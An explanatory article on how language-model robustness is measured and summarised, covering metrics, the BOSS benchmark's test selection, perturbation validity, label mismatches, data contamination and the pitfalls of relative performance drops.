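# Summarising and reporting how robust language models are across tasks, models and benchmark suites

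## What a table of robustness results contains

Robustness is how well a language model maintains its performance when its input differs from the data it is normally tested on. A model that sorts product reviews into positive and negative may do much worse on tweets, text full of typos, or sentences written to trick it. Researchers measure robustness by comparing two scores for the same model. The baseline score is its result on the ordinary test data, and the shifted score is its result on data that are perturbed, harder or from another source.

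One such comparison is easy to read, but studies rarely report just one. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current models on two benchmarks of long office and software jobs, with each job in one clean and twelve altered versions. Reporting every condition separately would give 260 scores. The main results table merges the twelve alterations and prints 40, which a reader must still combine to find the most robust model. The result can depend on small details. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that a single harmless change to the input, such as a typo, altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases.

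### Tasks, test sets, benchmarks and suites

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) defines a task as a particular specification of a problem, as represented in a dataset. In practice, the dataset is a collection of items, each with an input and a correct answer. A test set is a collection of items not used to train the model, and a metric turns the model's answers into a number. A test set and metric together become a benchmark once a research community adopts them to compare models. A suite is several benchmarks that people run and report together.

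Publications use these terms loosely, though. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" for what many papers call a benchmark. In *AgentPerturb*, a "task" is a single test item, so its "25 tasks" per benchmark are 25 items.

A table's contents can differ a lot between tasks. In sentiment analysis, the model classifies a text as positive, negative or neutral. A negative text might be "The zip broke on the second day". In natural language inference (NLI), the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies how they relate. If the premise is "A man is playing the guitar on stage", the hypothesis "A man is making music" follows from it (entailment), "The stage is empty" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "The man is famous" does neither (neutral).

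In named entity recognition (NER), the model must find the names in a text and label each one by the kind of thing it refers to. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder's *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* gives the example "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", in which the model should label U.N. as an organisation, Ekeus as a person and Baghdad as a location.

### Accuracy and F1

For sentiment analysis and NLI, the usual metric is accuracy, the percentage of items the model labels correctly. NIST, the US standards institute, points out that evaluators use this figure to measure both how well the model does on these items and how well it would do on the larger population of questions like them. With three labels, random guessing scores about 33%. If one label is more common than the others, always choosing it scores higher.

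Accuracy works badly for names, because most words are not names. A tagger that marks nothing at all gets four of the seven tokens in the Ekeus sentence right (official, heads, for, and the full stop). The English test set of CoNLL-2003 has 5,648 names among 46,435 words and punctuation marks, so a do-nothing tagger would look very good there. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder scored systems by F1 instead. It combines precision, the percentage of the names the model marked that are correct, with recall, the percentage of the names in the text that the model found:

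F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Under exact matching, a name counts as correct only if the model marks exactly the right words and gives them the right type. Suppose a sentence contains three names, U.N., Ekeus and Baghdad, and the model gets U.N. and Baghdad right but marks "official Ekeus" as the person. Two of its three finds are correct and it has found two of the three names, so precision, recall and F1 are all 67. If it had skipped Ekeus, precision would be 100, recall 67 and F1 80. A nearly correct find therefore lowers F1 more than a missed name does. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Named Entity Recognition from Deep Learning* (2019) also lists a relaxed rule that accepts a find if it gets part of the name. Under that rule, the model that marked "official Ekeus" would score 100 on all three measures.

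The averaging method also affects the score. Micro F1 pools the names of all types before computing precision and recall, so common types dominate the result, while macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each type. *A Finnish News Corpus for Named Entity Recognition* (2019) notes that the two are roughly equal only when the types are about equally common.

So a score of 40 in NLI doesn't show the same level of skill as a 40 in NER. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested T5-3B, a mid-sized model of the time, on the tasks in its BOSS suite without training it for them. The model scored 35.44 on the NLI set MNLI and 0 on the NER set Few-NERD. Guessing would earn about 35 on MNLI, so the model showed hardly more skill there than on Few-NERD. On another NLI set, ContractNLI, T5-3B and a different model, T0-3B, both scored exactly 46.29.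 Most likely, both models gave the same answer to every item, and that answer was right 46.29% of the time. If so, the score a model can get without any skill differs between test sets even within a task.

A point is also a larger share of the range in three-way accuracy than in F1, because random guessing and a perfect score are about 67 points apart in accuracy but 100 points apart in F1. Accuracy has a fixed denominator, the number of items, whereas the denominator of precision is the number of names the model marked.

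### Four kinds of robustness test

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) defines robustness in a way that covers most of the tests in use. A model f learns from examples drawn from a distribution D. The tester takes inputs x′ with correct answers y′ from a different distribution D′ and measures how often f(x′) = y′. The tests differ in where D′ comes from.

The simplest way to test robustness is to use test data for the same task from another source, for example by training a model on product reviews and testing it on tweets. The test items are unaltered. The difference between the two datasets, called the distribution shift, combines differences in vocabulary, length, subject matter and labelling habits that are hard to separate.

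A challenge set contains items that its builders write or select because they expect them to be hard for models. For ANLI, a natural language inference (NLI) set, people tried to write hypotheses that a model would answer wrongly, and they saw the model's answers as they worked.

A perturbation starts from an existing item and changes it a little, with a typo, a synonym or an extra space, in a way that should leave the right answer unchanged. Whether it really does so needs checking. Romanou and colleagues accept a change if it neither alters the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. They had a language model judge samples of every type of change, and three expert annotators judge samples of the riskiest types; 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. Other methods have done worse. Wang and colleagues cite a study of existing techniques in which a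 significant portion of the supposedly harmless edits changed the right answer, or left human raters disagreeing about it. A model that "fails" on such an item may have read it correctly. (Some tests change the right answer on purpose, and there a robust model has to change its answer too.)

An adversarial attack also edits existing items, but it searches for edits that exploit a model's weaknesses. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) gives a crude example in which adding "aaaabbbb" to the end of film reviews makes the model misclassify them. With an ordinary perturbation, every model can be tested on the same altered items. If the tester attacks each model separately, the items are tailored to each model, so a column of attack scores no longer compares models on a common test. Researchers can also save the output of an attack and test every model on it, which in effect makes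 it a challenge set. Yuan and colleagues did this for toxicity detection with AdvCivil, a set of online comments into which an attack had inserted typos and distracting sentences.

### Robustness Gym

By 2021 there was software for all of these tests, but each tool handled only some of them, so a team that wanted a broad evaluation had to combine several. Robustness Gym, which Goel and colleagues presented in January of that year, was an early attempt to bring the tests together in one tool. Its basic unit is the slice, which is any collection of evaluation examples, however the user obtained it.

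The toolkit sorts slices a little differently from the division above. It calls perturbations "transformations", uses "attacks" in the same sense, and groups challenge sets and data from elsewhere together as "evaluation sets". It also has subpopulations, which are parts of the ordinary test set, such as reviews of under 50 words, and need no new data. Users bundle slices into a TestBench, which records where each slice came from, and the software produces a Robustness Report showing the model's results on each slice.

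Goel and colleagues spent three hours testing a commercial sentiment system at Salesforce, using 172 subpopulations, four transformations and one outside dataset. Performance fell by up to 18% on some topics, by 6% under simulated typing errors and paraphrases, and by 5% on the outside dataset. The 18% is the worst result from 172 subpopulations, some of them presumably small, and a few bad results are to be expected among that many. The 5% comes from a single test, so these figures don't show which problem is most serious.

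Of 3,301 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, 197 (6%) had any evaluation information in their documentation. Robustness Gym made it easier to run the tests and print the results together, but readers still had to decide what to conclude from 177 results.

### Keeping the score and keeping the answer

"Robust" can mean that a model keeps the same score when its inputs change or that it keeps the same answers, and a model can keep its score even if many of its answers change. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and 70 right again after someone adds typos, its score is the same. But the two sets of 70 may have as few as 40 questions in common, in which case 60 answers have switched between right and wrong.

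Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) measured both in *SCORE*. They ran each model repeatedly on the same questions while varying the prompt, the order of the answer choices or the random seed. They then calculated the share of all possible pairs of a model's answers to each question that agree, and averaged this over the questions to get a consistency rate. For example, if a model answers a question A, A, A, B and C, three of the ten pairs agree, so the question contributes 30% to the average.

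When only the seed changed, the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, moved by 2.32%, but its consistency rate was 54.4%. Qwen-2 7B, the smallest of the nine models tested, had the highest consistency, 92.5% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, but its accuracy was low, so many of the answers it repeated were wrong. The relationship between accuracy and consistency may depend on model size. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.51 between them among smaller models and 0.79 among larger ones.

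Papers also differ in what they mean by "consistency". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for the same behaviour on repeated runs under identical conditions, and uses "robustness" for graceful degradation when conditions change. This is clearer than the usage in *SCORE*, where the consistency rate also covers changes of prompt. A table of scores lets a reader check only whether a model's score stayed the same, so anyone who wants to know whether its answers did needs the answers to each item.

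### Models by tasks by conditions

Ordinary benchmark results form a two-dimensional table, which *Vygotsky Distance* (2024) describes as one row per model and one column per task. A robustness study adds a third dimension, the condition. Each model has a baseline score on each task, plus a score for each new source, challenge set, perturbation or attack. Each score summarises results on individual items, sometimes with several attempts per item. In *Brittlebench*, the raw data for one model on one benchmark form a grid of items by perturbations, with a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one.

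Getting from this block to one number per model takes at least seven decisions:

1. Which conditions to include, and whether a typo test and a challenge set belong in the same average.
2. What to record for each comparison: the shifted score itself, the absolute drop (baseline score minus shifted score, in percentage points) or the relative drop (the absolute drop divided by the baseline score).
3. Where to measure the drop from: the model's score on its usual data, or the score that a model trained on the new data would reach.
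4. Whether to allow for general ability, since a model that is better at the task will often score higher under every condition.
5. How to combine the conditions within a task, for instance by the mean or by the worst case.
6. How to combine tasks whose scores are different kinds of number, and what weight to give each.
7. How to show how much of the result could be chance.

Published studies aggregate robustness results in different ways. Romanou and colleagues take the largest drop for each group of perturbations, then average these worst cases over six benchmarks. The order of the steps also affects the result, even when each calculation is valid. On Toolathlon, one of the two benchmarks in *AgentPerturb*, the ten models average 25.0 on clean items and 18.4 on perturbed ones, so Xu and colleagues report a relative drop of 26.4%. Calculating each model's relative drop first and then averaging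 gives 29.9%.

### The BOSS scores

BOSS provides a table small enough to check by hand. Each of its five tasks has one large baseline dataset and three shifted ones. Yuan and colleagues chose the shifted datasets partly because a model trained on the baseline data did badly on them. Two entries for each of three tasks are enough here.

The first entry is a small model fine-tuned (trained further) on the task's baseline dataset. This model is T5 for sentiment and NLI, and DeBERTa for NER. The preprint reports the same scores for the "base" size in one place and the "large" size in another, so the size is unclear. The second entry is OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo used zero-shot, meaning it received an instruction and the list of possible labels but no worked examples. Both entries date from 2023 and are far behind current models, so the scores are useful only for the arithmetic.

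| Task and metric | Test set | Contents | Test items | Fine-tuned small model | gpt-3.5-turbo, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | Amazon (baseline) | Product reviews | 38,905 | 90.94 | 85.63 |
| | DynaSent | Deliberately hard sentences | 4,320 | 47.38 | 74.46 |
| | SemEval | Tweets | 20,622 | 49.90 | 68.33 |
| | SST | Sentences from film reviews | 1,067 | 75.16 | 77.04 |
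| NLI (accuracy) | MNLI (baseline) | Written and spoken English | 9,815 | 89.40 | 68.78 |
| | ANLI | Hypotheses meant to fool a model | 3,200 | 36.19 | 46.84 |
| | ContractNLI | Contracts | 2,091 | 37.06 | 50.82 |
| | WANLI | Machine-written items on hard patterns | 5,000 | 63.32 | 48.95 |
| NER (micro F1) | Few-NERD (baseline) | Wikipedia | 37,649 | 79.89 | 36.53 |
| | CoNLL | Reuters news | 3,454 | 69.10 | 51.36 |
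| | E-NER | Legal text | 11,692 | 48.01 | 30.29 |
| | WNUT | Social media posts | 1,288 | 45.45 | 33.35 |

The rows within a task can differ in label balance, label set and text length, as well as in source. Yuan and colleagues balanced the three sentiment labels but left the NLI labels as they found them. Among the NER datasets, Few-NERD has eight entity types, WNUT has six, and CoNLL and E-NER have four each. ContractNLI premises average about 1,700 words, compared with 19 in MNLI.

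The word "baseline" also fits the fine-tuned models' column better than gpt-3.5-turbo's. The fine-tuned models were trained on Amazon, MNLI and Few-NERD, so the remaining sets are a shift from their training data. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which of the twelve sets count as a shift for gpt-3.5-turbo, because large models learn from huge amounts of public text that may include the test data.

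## Choosing the tests that go into the summary

Yuan and colleagues chose the BOSS test sets from a longer list of candidates that they gathered from three public sites. Like any robustness summary, the average drop in BOSS depends on the choice of tests as well as on the models.

### The BOSS selection procedure

The first step is to choose the source dataset, which is used to train the model and measure its baseline score. It should be large and varied, so that the model learns the task rather than the quirks of one kind of text. For sentiment analysis, Yuan and colleagues considered seven datasets. They ruled out DSC and IMDb as the source because they have no neutral label, and SemEval and SST because they have fewer than 10,000 training examples per label. They preferred Amazon to Yelp because Amazon's reviews cover 29 product categories.

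Next, Yuan and colleagues looked for shifted sets that differ from the source in meaning. They used a model called SimCSE to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then averaged these lists over each dataset and calculated how similar the averages were, with identical datasets scoring 100. They also allowed at most one dataset per text source.

Finally, they trained T5 on Amazon, tested it on the other six datasets and gave preference to those with the largest drops.

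| Candidate | Contents | Labels | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy after training on Amazon | In BOSS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Product reviews | 2 | 86.02 | 95.63 | No |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 2 | 36.67 | 92.69 | No |
| Yelp | Reviews from Yelp | 3 | 49.22 | 89.25 | No |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 3 | 33.70 | 75.16 | Yes |
| SemEval | Tweets | 3 | 24.74 | 49.90 | Yes |
| DynaSent | Deliberately hard sentences | 3 | 57.30 | 47.38 | Yes |

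BOSS includes the three datasets with the lowest scores and leaves out the three with the highest, but the drop in score was only part of the reason. Yuan and colleagues class DSC and Yelp as product reviews, like Amazon, so the rule of one dataset per source excludes them. For film reviews, they chose SST over IMDb because SST was less similar to Amazon and the model did worse on it.

Still, the effect on the summary is large. The model scores 90.94 at baseline and averages 57.48 on the three selected sets, a drop of 33.5 points. On the three rejected sets it averages 92.52, slightly above the baseline. DSC and IMDb are probably easier partly because they have only two labels. Just replacing SST with IMDb would reduce the average drop from 33.5 points to 27.6.

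The NLI candidates show a similar split, with an average drop of 43.9 points on the three selected sets and 13.4 on the four rejected ones. For NER, Yuan and colleagues found only four candidates besides Few-NERD and rejected one, CrossNER, because it also consists of Wikipedia text. The model did worse on CrossNER (66.63) than on CoNLL (69.10), which they kept. The average NER drop is 25.7 points, so models look more robust in NER than in NLI, but only the NLI sets were filtered for difficulty.

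Yuan and colleagues usually put difficulty ahead of dissimilarity when the two conflicted. In question answering, the source was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They kept AdversarialQA, despite its similarity of 96.29 to SQuAD, because its writers had designed it to expose weaknesses in models trained on SQuAD. They rejected SQuAD Shifts, the least similar candidate at 42.83, because the model still scored 89.02 on it. In NLI, they rejected a small set called CB for its similarity to MNLI (68.11) but kept WANLI (85.23), arguing that a set derived from MNLI will naturally resemble it. The model scored almost the same on both. They also kept DynaSent, which is more similar to Amazon than IMDb or Yelp is. BOSS is therefore closer to a collection of hard tests than to a sample of unfamiliar text.

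### The case for hard tests, and its cost

Hard tests have an advantage because a test that every model passes can't show which model is more robust. Yuan and colleagues wanted a suite that would stay useful as models improved. They were also reacting to a habit of picking datasets because earlier papers had used them. One popular pair for testing robustness was IMDb and SST, which both consist of film reviews and have a similarity of 84.62.

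However, the average drop no longer estimates what a user would experience. A company that trains a classifier on Amazon reviews should expect no drop on full-length film reviews, judging by the IMDb score, but a drop of about 41 points on tweets. The average of 33.5 describes neither case, and few users will encounter tweets, film sentences and trick sentences in equal parts. Such an average can still show that a model has serious weaknesses.

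Selecting tests by one model's failures also makes comparisons between models less fair. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using each of 18 "adversary" models to filter out easy test items. Stronger adversaries produced tests that were harder for all the models. In smaller experiments on ANLI and AdversarialQA, where people had written items to fool a particular model, scores fell across models, but that model's score fell disproportionately.

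In the running example, Yuan and colleagues chose the test sets using the same fine-tuned model scores that appear in the BOSS table, but they didn't use gpt-3.5-turbo's scores. Gpt-3.5-turbo's 27-point lead on DynaSent is probably too big for selection alone to explain, but its 2-point lead on SST might not be. Readers can't check this because the preprint gives no gpt-3.5-turbo scores for the rejected sets.

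### Tests that models have already solved

Many studies have the opposite problem and use tests that are too easy. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) went through 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and listed the datasets each one used for training and testing. After filtering, they had 101 train-test splits (pairs of a training set and a test set). They fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, and tested them on these splits.

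They counted a split as largely solved if at least one model scored over 90% on the usual test set and lost no more than 3 points on the shifted one. Fourteen splits met this standard, most of them with a small model. For example, after training on IMDb, RoBERTa-Large scored 92.43 on IMDb and 94.89 on Amazon reviews. Together with the BOSS figures, this suggests that moving between film and product reviews does little to lower scores in either direction.

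The 90% condition is there because a small drop between two low scores doesn't mean the problem is solved, and a larger drop may appear once the baseline improves. Mistral-7B, which Gupta and colleagues prompted with a few examples instead of fine-tuning, often had similar scores on both test sets because both were low.

Challenge sets gave different results depending on the task. Gupta and colleagues looked at models with at least 85% on the usual test and recorded the best score on each challenge set:

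- In sentiment analysis, the best models scored between 94.5 and 99.6, so these sets no longer cause much trouble.
- In NLI, the best scores on the three rounds of ANLI were 66.0, 53.5 and 49.6. But on Breaking NLI, an older challenge set, the best score was 97.9.
- In reading comprehension, the best model scored 64.1 on Quoref and 66.6 on NewsQA.

A summary that includes challenge sets for sentiment but not for NLI will make models look much more robust than one that does the reverse. Gupta and colleagues recommend stating which type of shift a study targets, since challenge sets may not reflect ordinary changes of subject or genre.

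These results are from 2023, so a list of hard tests based on them needs updating. ANLI is still fairly hard. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large language models on it, and the best, Grok 4.7, averaged 77.9% over the three rounds.

In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a way to detect solved tests from published scores. They collected results for 117 models on 158 benchmarks and rated each benchmark on how well it separates models, how much room for improvement remains, and how many capable models have reported scores on it. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ranked 140th. Its average score, weighted towards stronger models, was about 92%.

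The rating for remaining room is the most useful of these for robustness tests. The third rating rewards popularity, so a newly written test would do badly on it. The separation rating partly depends on the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range. If all the scores lie between 98 and 99, a pair that differs by 0.03 points counts towards that share. HumanEval, an old coding benchmark, got a perfect result on this measure based on only four models.

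Zhu and colleagues would keep solved benchmarks only as basic sanity checks. That seems right for robustness too, as long as the report still lists them. If a team removes every test that models pass without saying so, its average drop will be biased in the same way as the average drop in BOSS.

### Altered items that no longer have the same answer

Edits that accidentally change the right answer are a particular problem in NLI, where one word can change the relation between two sentences. "A man is playing the guitar on stage" entails "A man is making music", but if an edit changes "playing" to "holding", the right answer becomes "neutral".

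Gupta and colleagues measured how often this happens with five well-known attack methods. The usual attack success rate is the share of correctly answered items for which the attack finds an edit that changes the model's answer. They also required that the edit leave the true answer unchanged and go unnoticed by a detector of tampered text. They used GPT-4 to judge the true answers, with an estimated error rate of 10–20%.

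The success rates fell sharply. TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with supposed synonyms, fell from 94.9% to 6% against GPT2-XL on MNLI. But the detector probably caused much of this drop, because Gupta and colleagues had trained it on TextFooler's own output. For three of the five attacks, the true answer changed in about 40% of MNLI items on average. If an attack flips 95 answers out of 100 and 40 of those items have a new correct answer, 55 real failures remain. That is far fewer than 95, but it also means that a model running without a detector would probably fail more often than the 6% figure suggests.

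One of the researchers also read a sample of the altered texts. In MNLI, 35% of TextFooler's items were invalid, because they were incomprehensible or could reasonably take more than one label. For DeepWordBug, which edits individual characters, the figure was 17%. In news topic classification, the figures were 12% and 4%, presumably because a few bad synonyms don't change a text's topic. The same attack can therefore exaggerate fragility much more in one task than in another.

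Valid items can also cause large drops. In *NL-Augmenter*, Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021) collected 117 ways of altering text and had people tag each one for its effect on meaning. The 22 alterations tagged as highly meaning-preserving caused larger average drops than 20 tagged as possibly changing the meaning. Swapping letters for similar-looking ones leaves text that people can usually still read, but it reduced RoBERTa-Large's accuracy on MNLI from 91 to 47. Thirty alterations to vocabulary lowered the same model's accuracy by an average of only 4.4 points, although they changed just 64% of the sentences. Whether a model looks fragile can therefore depend on the balance between character edits and word edits in a suite.

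However, a tag for a whole type of alteration gives little information about any particular item. A synonym tool may work well on most sentences but ruin others, so someone still has to read a sample of the output, as Romanou and colleagues did for *Brittlebench*.

### Datasets with different labels

When test data comes from another source, the texts are intact but the labels may not match those used in training. Few-NERD divides names into person, location, organisation, building, art, product, event and miscellaneous, whereas CoNLL has only person, location, organisation and miscellaneous. A model trained on Few-NERD may label a film as art, while CoNLL labels it miscellaneous. Exact matching then lowers both precision and recall, even though the model found the name and labelled it correctly under Few-NERD's scheme.

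Testers deal with this by mapping one set of labels onto the other, which takes judgement. For CrossNER, Yuan and colleagues put songs under art but albums under product. For WNUT, they merge "corporation" and "group" into organisation. The version of E-NER they use puts all legal entities under miscellaneous. If that includes courts, a model that labels a court as an organisation is marked wrong, although most readers would call a court an organisation too.

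The effect on F1 can be large. Suppose a test set has 100 names, and a model finds all of them and labels them correctly by the rules it learned in training. If 20 of the names have a different type under the new rules, precision, recall and F1 are all 80, even though the model didn't misread any of the text.

It is unclear how much this contributes to the NER drops in BOSS. Yuan and colleagues write in one place that they converted the labels to the CoNLL scheme for the dataset-selection experiment and used the Few-NERD scheme elsewhere, but in another that they converted the candidates to the Few-NERD scheme. The scores in both experiments are identical to two decimals, which would be surprising if the labels had differed. A tester could estimate the effect by scoring the model twice, once normally and once on whether it found the right words regardless of type. If the drop is much smaller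 when type is ignored, the types account for much of it.

Datasets can also use the same label name for different things. In the Amazon data, "neutral" means a three-star review, which often mixes praise and complaints, while a neutral tweet may only state a fact. The model did well on IMDb and DSC, which have no neutral label, and on Yelp, where neutral also means three stars. It did worst on SemEval and DynaSent. The neutral label may therefore cause part of the drop, but the texts in those two sets are also much shorter than Amazon's, so we can't tell from the scores alone.

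### Test data the model may have seen

Testers often can't tell which datasets are out-of-distribution for a large language model, meaning different from its training data, because these models learn from so much public text and developers rarely publish the full training data. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) still lists BOSS and ANLI as out-of-distribution benchmarks for these models, but ANLI has been public since 2020, and most of its premises come from Wikipedia. According to Yuan and colleagues, the only certain shift for large models is in time, when the test data appeared after the training data were collected.

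Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C, a standard robustness test for image recognition, uses distortions such as blur and compression artefacts, which are common in images from the web. Newer models that do better on it may be more robust in general, or may just have seen those distortions in training. Typos are also common on the web, so typo tests for language models are open to the same doubt.

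Contamination (exposure to test data) can make a drop in score look too small or too large. Suppose a model that had seen neither test set would score 80 on the baseline set and 65 on the shifted set. The drop falls from 15 points to 5 if exposure adds 10 points to the shifted score, and rises to 25 if it adds them to the baseline score instead.

Removing exact copies of test items from the training data can leave reworded versions behind. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in the coding benchmark MBPP and for 76% of those in CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

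Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned models on data with about 4 such duplicates per 10,000 items, which they estimate is the natural rate. Scores on the reasoning benchmark MuSR rose by 10–11 points, even on questions that had no duplicate in the training data. Gains of this kind mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks in their experiments. They didn't study robustness tests, but their results suggest that contamination of a baseline benchmark could raise a model's score on it while barely changing the score on a shifted set from another source. The model would then look less robust than it is.

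Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether contamination explains robustness in NLI. They removed all the nouns from MNLI and ANLI items, which often leaves too little for a person to work out the answer. A model that still does well must be relying on something else, such as memory of the original item or a giveaway in the wording. Models that answered without reasoning first kept 36–72% of their advantage over random guessing on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI.

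Memory doesn't seem to be the main reason. In an open collection of training data, the researchers found the premises of about 72% of items in the first ANLI round, compared with 21% for MNLI, but the longer hypotheses almost never appeared. Of 80 comparisons between items with familiar and unfamiliar premises, seven showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

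Their best evidence comes from 368 new items, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some of the hypotheses imitate the style of MNLI, while others avoid its known giveaways, such as "not" in contradictions. All eight models coped better with losing the nouns on the MNLI-style items than on the others, even though they can't have seen these items before. When only nouns and verbs were left, which removes words like "not", the advantage reversed in all seven models tested. So high robustness on MNLI may largely reflect how people wrote its hypotheses. However, the new set is small, and only one person checked most of the items. Models whose training data is secret may also have memorised MNLI itself.

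*None of the Others* (2025) lists other ways to look for contamination: checking release dates, searching the web and prompting a model to see whether it reproduces test items. It warns that model updates and indirect leaks limit all of them. New test items take more work but give a clearer answer, at least until they also end up in training data.

### A selection procedure

1. Decide what the summary should estimate. To predict the drop users will see, choose sources that resemble their texts, before looking at any scores. To find weaknesses, choose hard tests and don't present the average as a forecast.
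2. List every candidate, including the rejected ones, with the reason for each decision. Publish scores on the rejected sets where they exist.
3. If difficulty is a criterion, measure it with several models that won't appear in the final comparison.
4. Compare the label definitions as well as the label names. For NER, publish the mapping and a second score that ignores types.
5. Read a random sample of altered items for each task and each type of alteration. Remove invalid items and report how many there were.
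6. Compare the release date of each test with the training cut-off of each model, and add some newly written items if possible. For NLI, check how well a simple classifier does when it sees only the hypothesis.
7. After running the models, move tests that all of them pass into a separate list of solved tests, and publish the average drop with and without them.

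## Measuring one comparison, and how relative drops mislead

Each comparison gives two numbers, the baseline score and the shifted score. Papers usually reduce these to one number, often the relative drop, but the choice of formula can change which of two models looks more robust.

### Seven formulas

In the table below, b is the baseline score and s is the shifted score, both as fractions between 0 and 1, and c is the score expected from guessing. The last column applies each formula to the scores of the fine-tuned NLI model from the BOSS table, which were 89.40 on MNLI and 36.19 on ANLI.

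| Measure | Formula | Question | MNLI to ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted score | s | How often is the model right on the new data? | 36.2% |
| Absolute drop | b − s | How many more items per hundred does it get wrong? | 53.2 points |
| Relative drop (PDR) | (b − s) / b | What share of its baseline score does it lose? | 59.5% |
| Ratio of error rates | (1 − s) / (1 − b) | How many times as many errors does it make? | 6.0 |
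| Change in log-odds | ln(s / (1 − s)) − ln(b / (1 − b)) | By what factor do its odds of being right change? | −2.70 |
| Chance-corrected drop | (b − s) / (b − c) | What share of its lead over guessing does it lose? | 94.9% |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √s − 2 arcsin √b | How easily could samples of a given size detect the change? | −1.19 |

Odds are the number of right answers per wrong one. This model's odds were 8.4 on MNLI (0.894 / 0.106) and 0.57 on ANLI. They fell by a factor of about 15, and the natural logarithm of 15 is about 2.7.

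Scores near 0 or 100 vary less between random samples of items than scores near 50, so a given difference is easier to detect there. Cohen's h accounts for this by using an arcsine transformation to stretch the ends of the scale. A negative h or a negative change in log-odds means that the score fell.

The shifted score, absolute drop and relative drop work with any metric. The error ratio, log-odds and Cohen's h are meant for scores that are a share of items, which includes accuracy but not F1.

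### Where the relative drop comes from

The name "performance drop rate" (PDR) comes from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, a study first released as *PromptBench*. They altered the instructions that tell a model what to do, rather than the test items, and tried 4,788 altered prompts across 13 datasets. They used accuracy for classification, F1 for reading comprehension and BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, for translation. Since both the metrics and the baseline scores varied, they argued that absolute drops might not be comparable, and introduced this formula:

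PDR = 1 − (total score with the altered prompt / total score with the original prompt)

Both totals cover the same items, so this is the relative drop. The average PDR ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4 and UL2 to 0.69 for Vicuna-13B, an early open model. (GPT-4's result may be flattering, because Zhu and colleagues tested it on prompts built to fool ChatGPT.)

*Too Big to Fool* (2024) argues for the relative drop with an example. If model A falls from 80% to 75% and model B from 60% to 55%, both lose 5 points, but B loses a larger share of its original score (8.33%, compared with 6.25% for A).

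### Weak models have little to lose

The next table applies the formulas to the whole running example. Each shifted score is the mean score across the task's three shifted sets, and the chance-corrected drop uses one third as the score for guessing.

| Task | Model | Baseline | Mean shifted score | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Error ratio | Change in log-odds | Chance-corrected drop | Cohen's h |
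|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Fine-tuned | 90.94 | 57.48 | 33.5 | 36.8% | 4.7 | −2.00 | 58% | −0.81 |
| | gpt-3.5-turbo | 85.63 | 73.28 | 12.4 | 14.4% | 1.9 | −0.78 | 24% | −0.31 |
| NLI | Fine-tuned | 89.40 | 45.52 | 43.9 | 49.1% | 5.1 | −2.31 | 78% | −1.00 |
| | gpt-3.5-turbo | 68.78 | 48.87 | 19.9 | 28.9% | 1.6 | −0.84 | 56% | −0.41 |
| NER | Fine-tuned | 79.89 | 54.19 | 25.7 | 32.2% | – | – | – | – |
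| | gpt-3.5-turbo | 36.53 | 38.33 | −1.8 | −4.9% | – | – | – | – |

Gpt-3.5-turbo has a smaller relative drop than the fine-tuned model on all three tasks. In sentiment analysis, it also scores higher on each of the three shifted sets. In NLI, its mean score on the shifted sets is higher, although the fine-tuned model beats it by 14 points on WANLI.

In NER, the relative drop is misleading. Gpt-3.5-turbo's relative drop of −4.9% means it did slightly better on the shifted sets than on Few-NERD, while the fine-tuned model lost 32.2% of its score. Yet the fine-tuned model is ahead on every shifted set, by 12 to 18 points. Someone who needs to find names in legal documents would do better with the fine-tuned model, but a ranking by relative drop puts gpt-3.5-turbo first.

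The absolute drop gives the same misleading order. A model that starts at 36.53 has few points to lose, and typos never affect a model that ignores its input entirely. Dividing by the baseline offsets this a little, as the example from *Too Big to Fool* shows, but only if the weak model's score drops.

*Robust Onion* (2026), which tests image-recognition models on noisy pictures, measures robustness as one minus the relative drop. It describes this measure as independent of absolute performance, but in its results the measure rises roughly in line with accuracy. Dividing the drop by the baseline removes the units, but the result can still depend on how good the model is.

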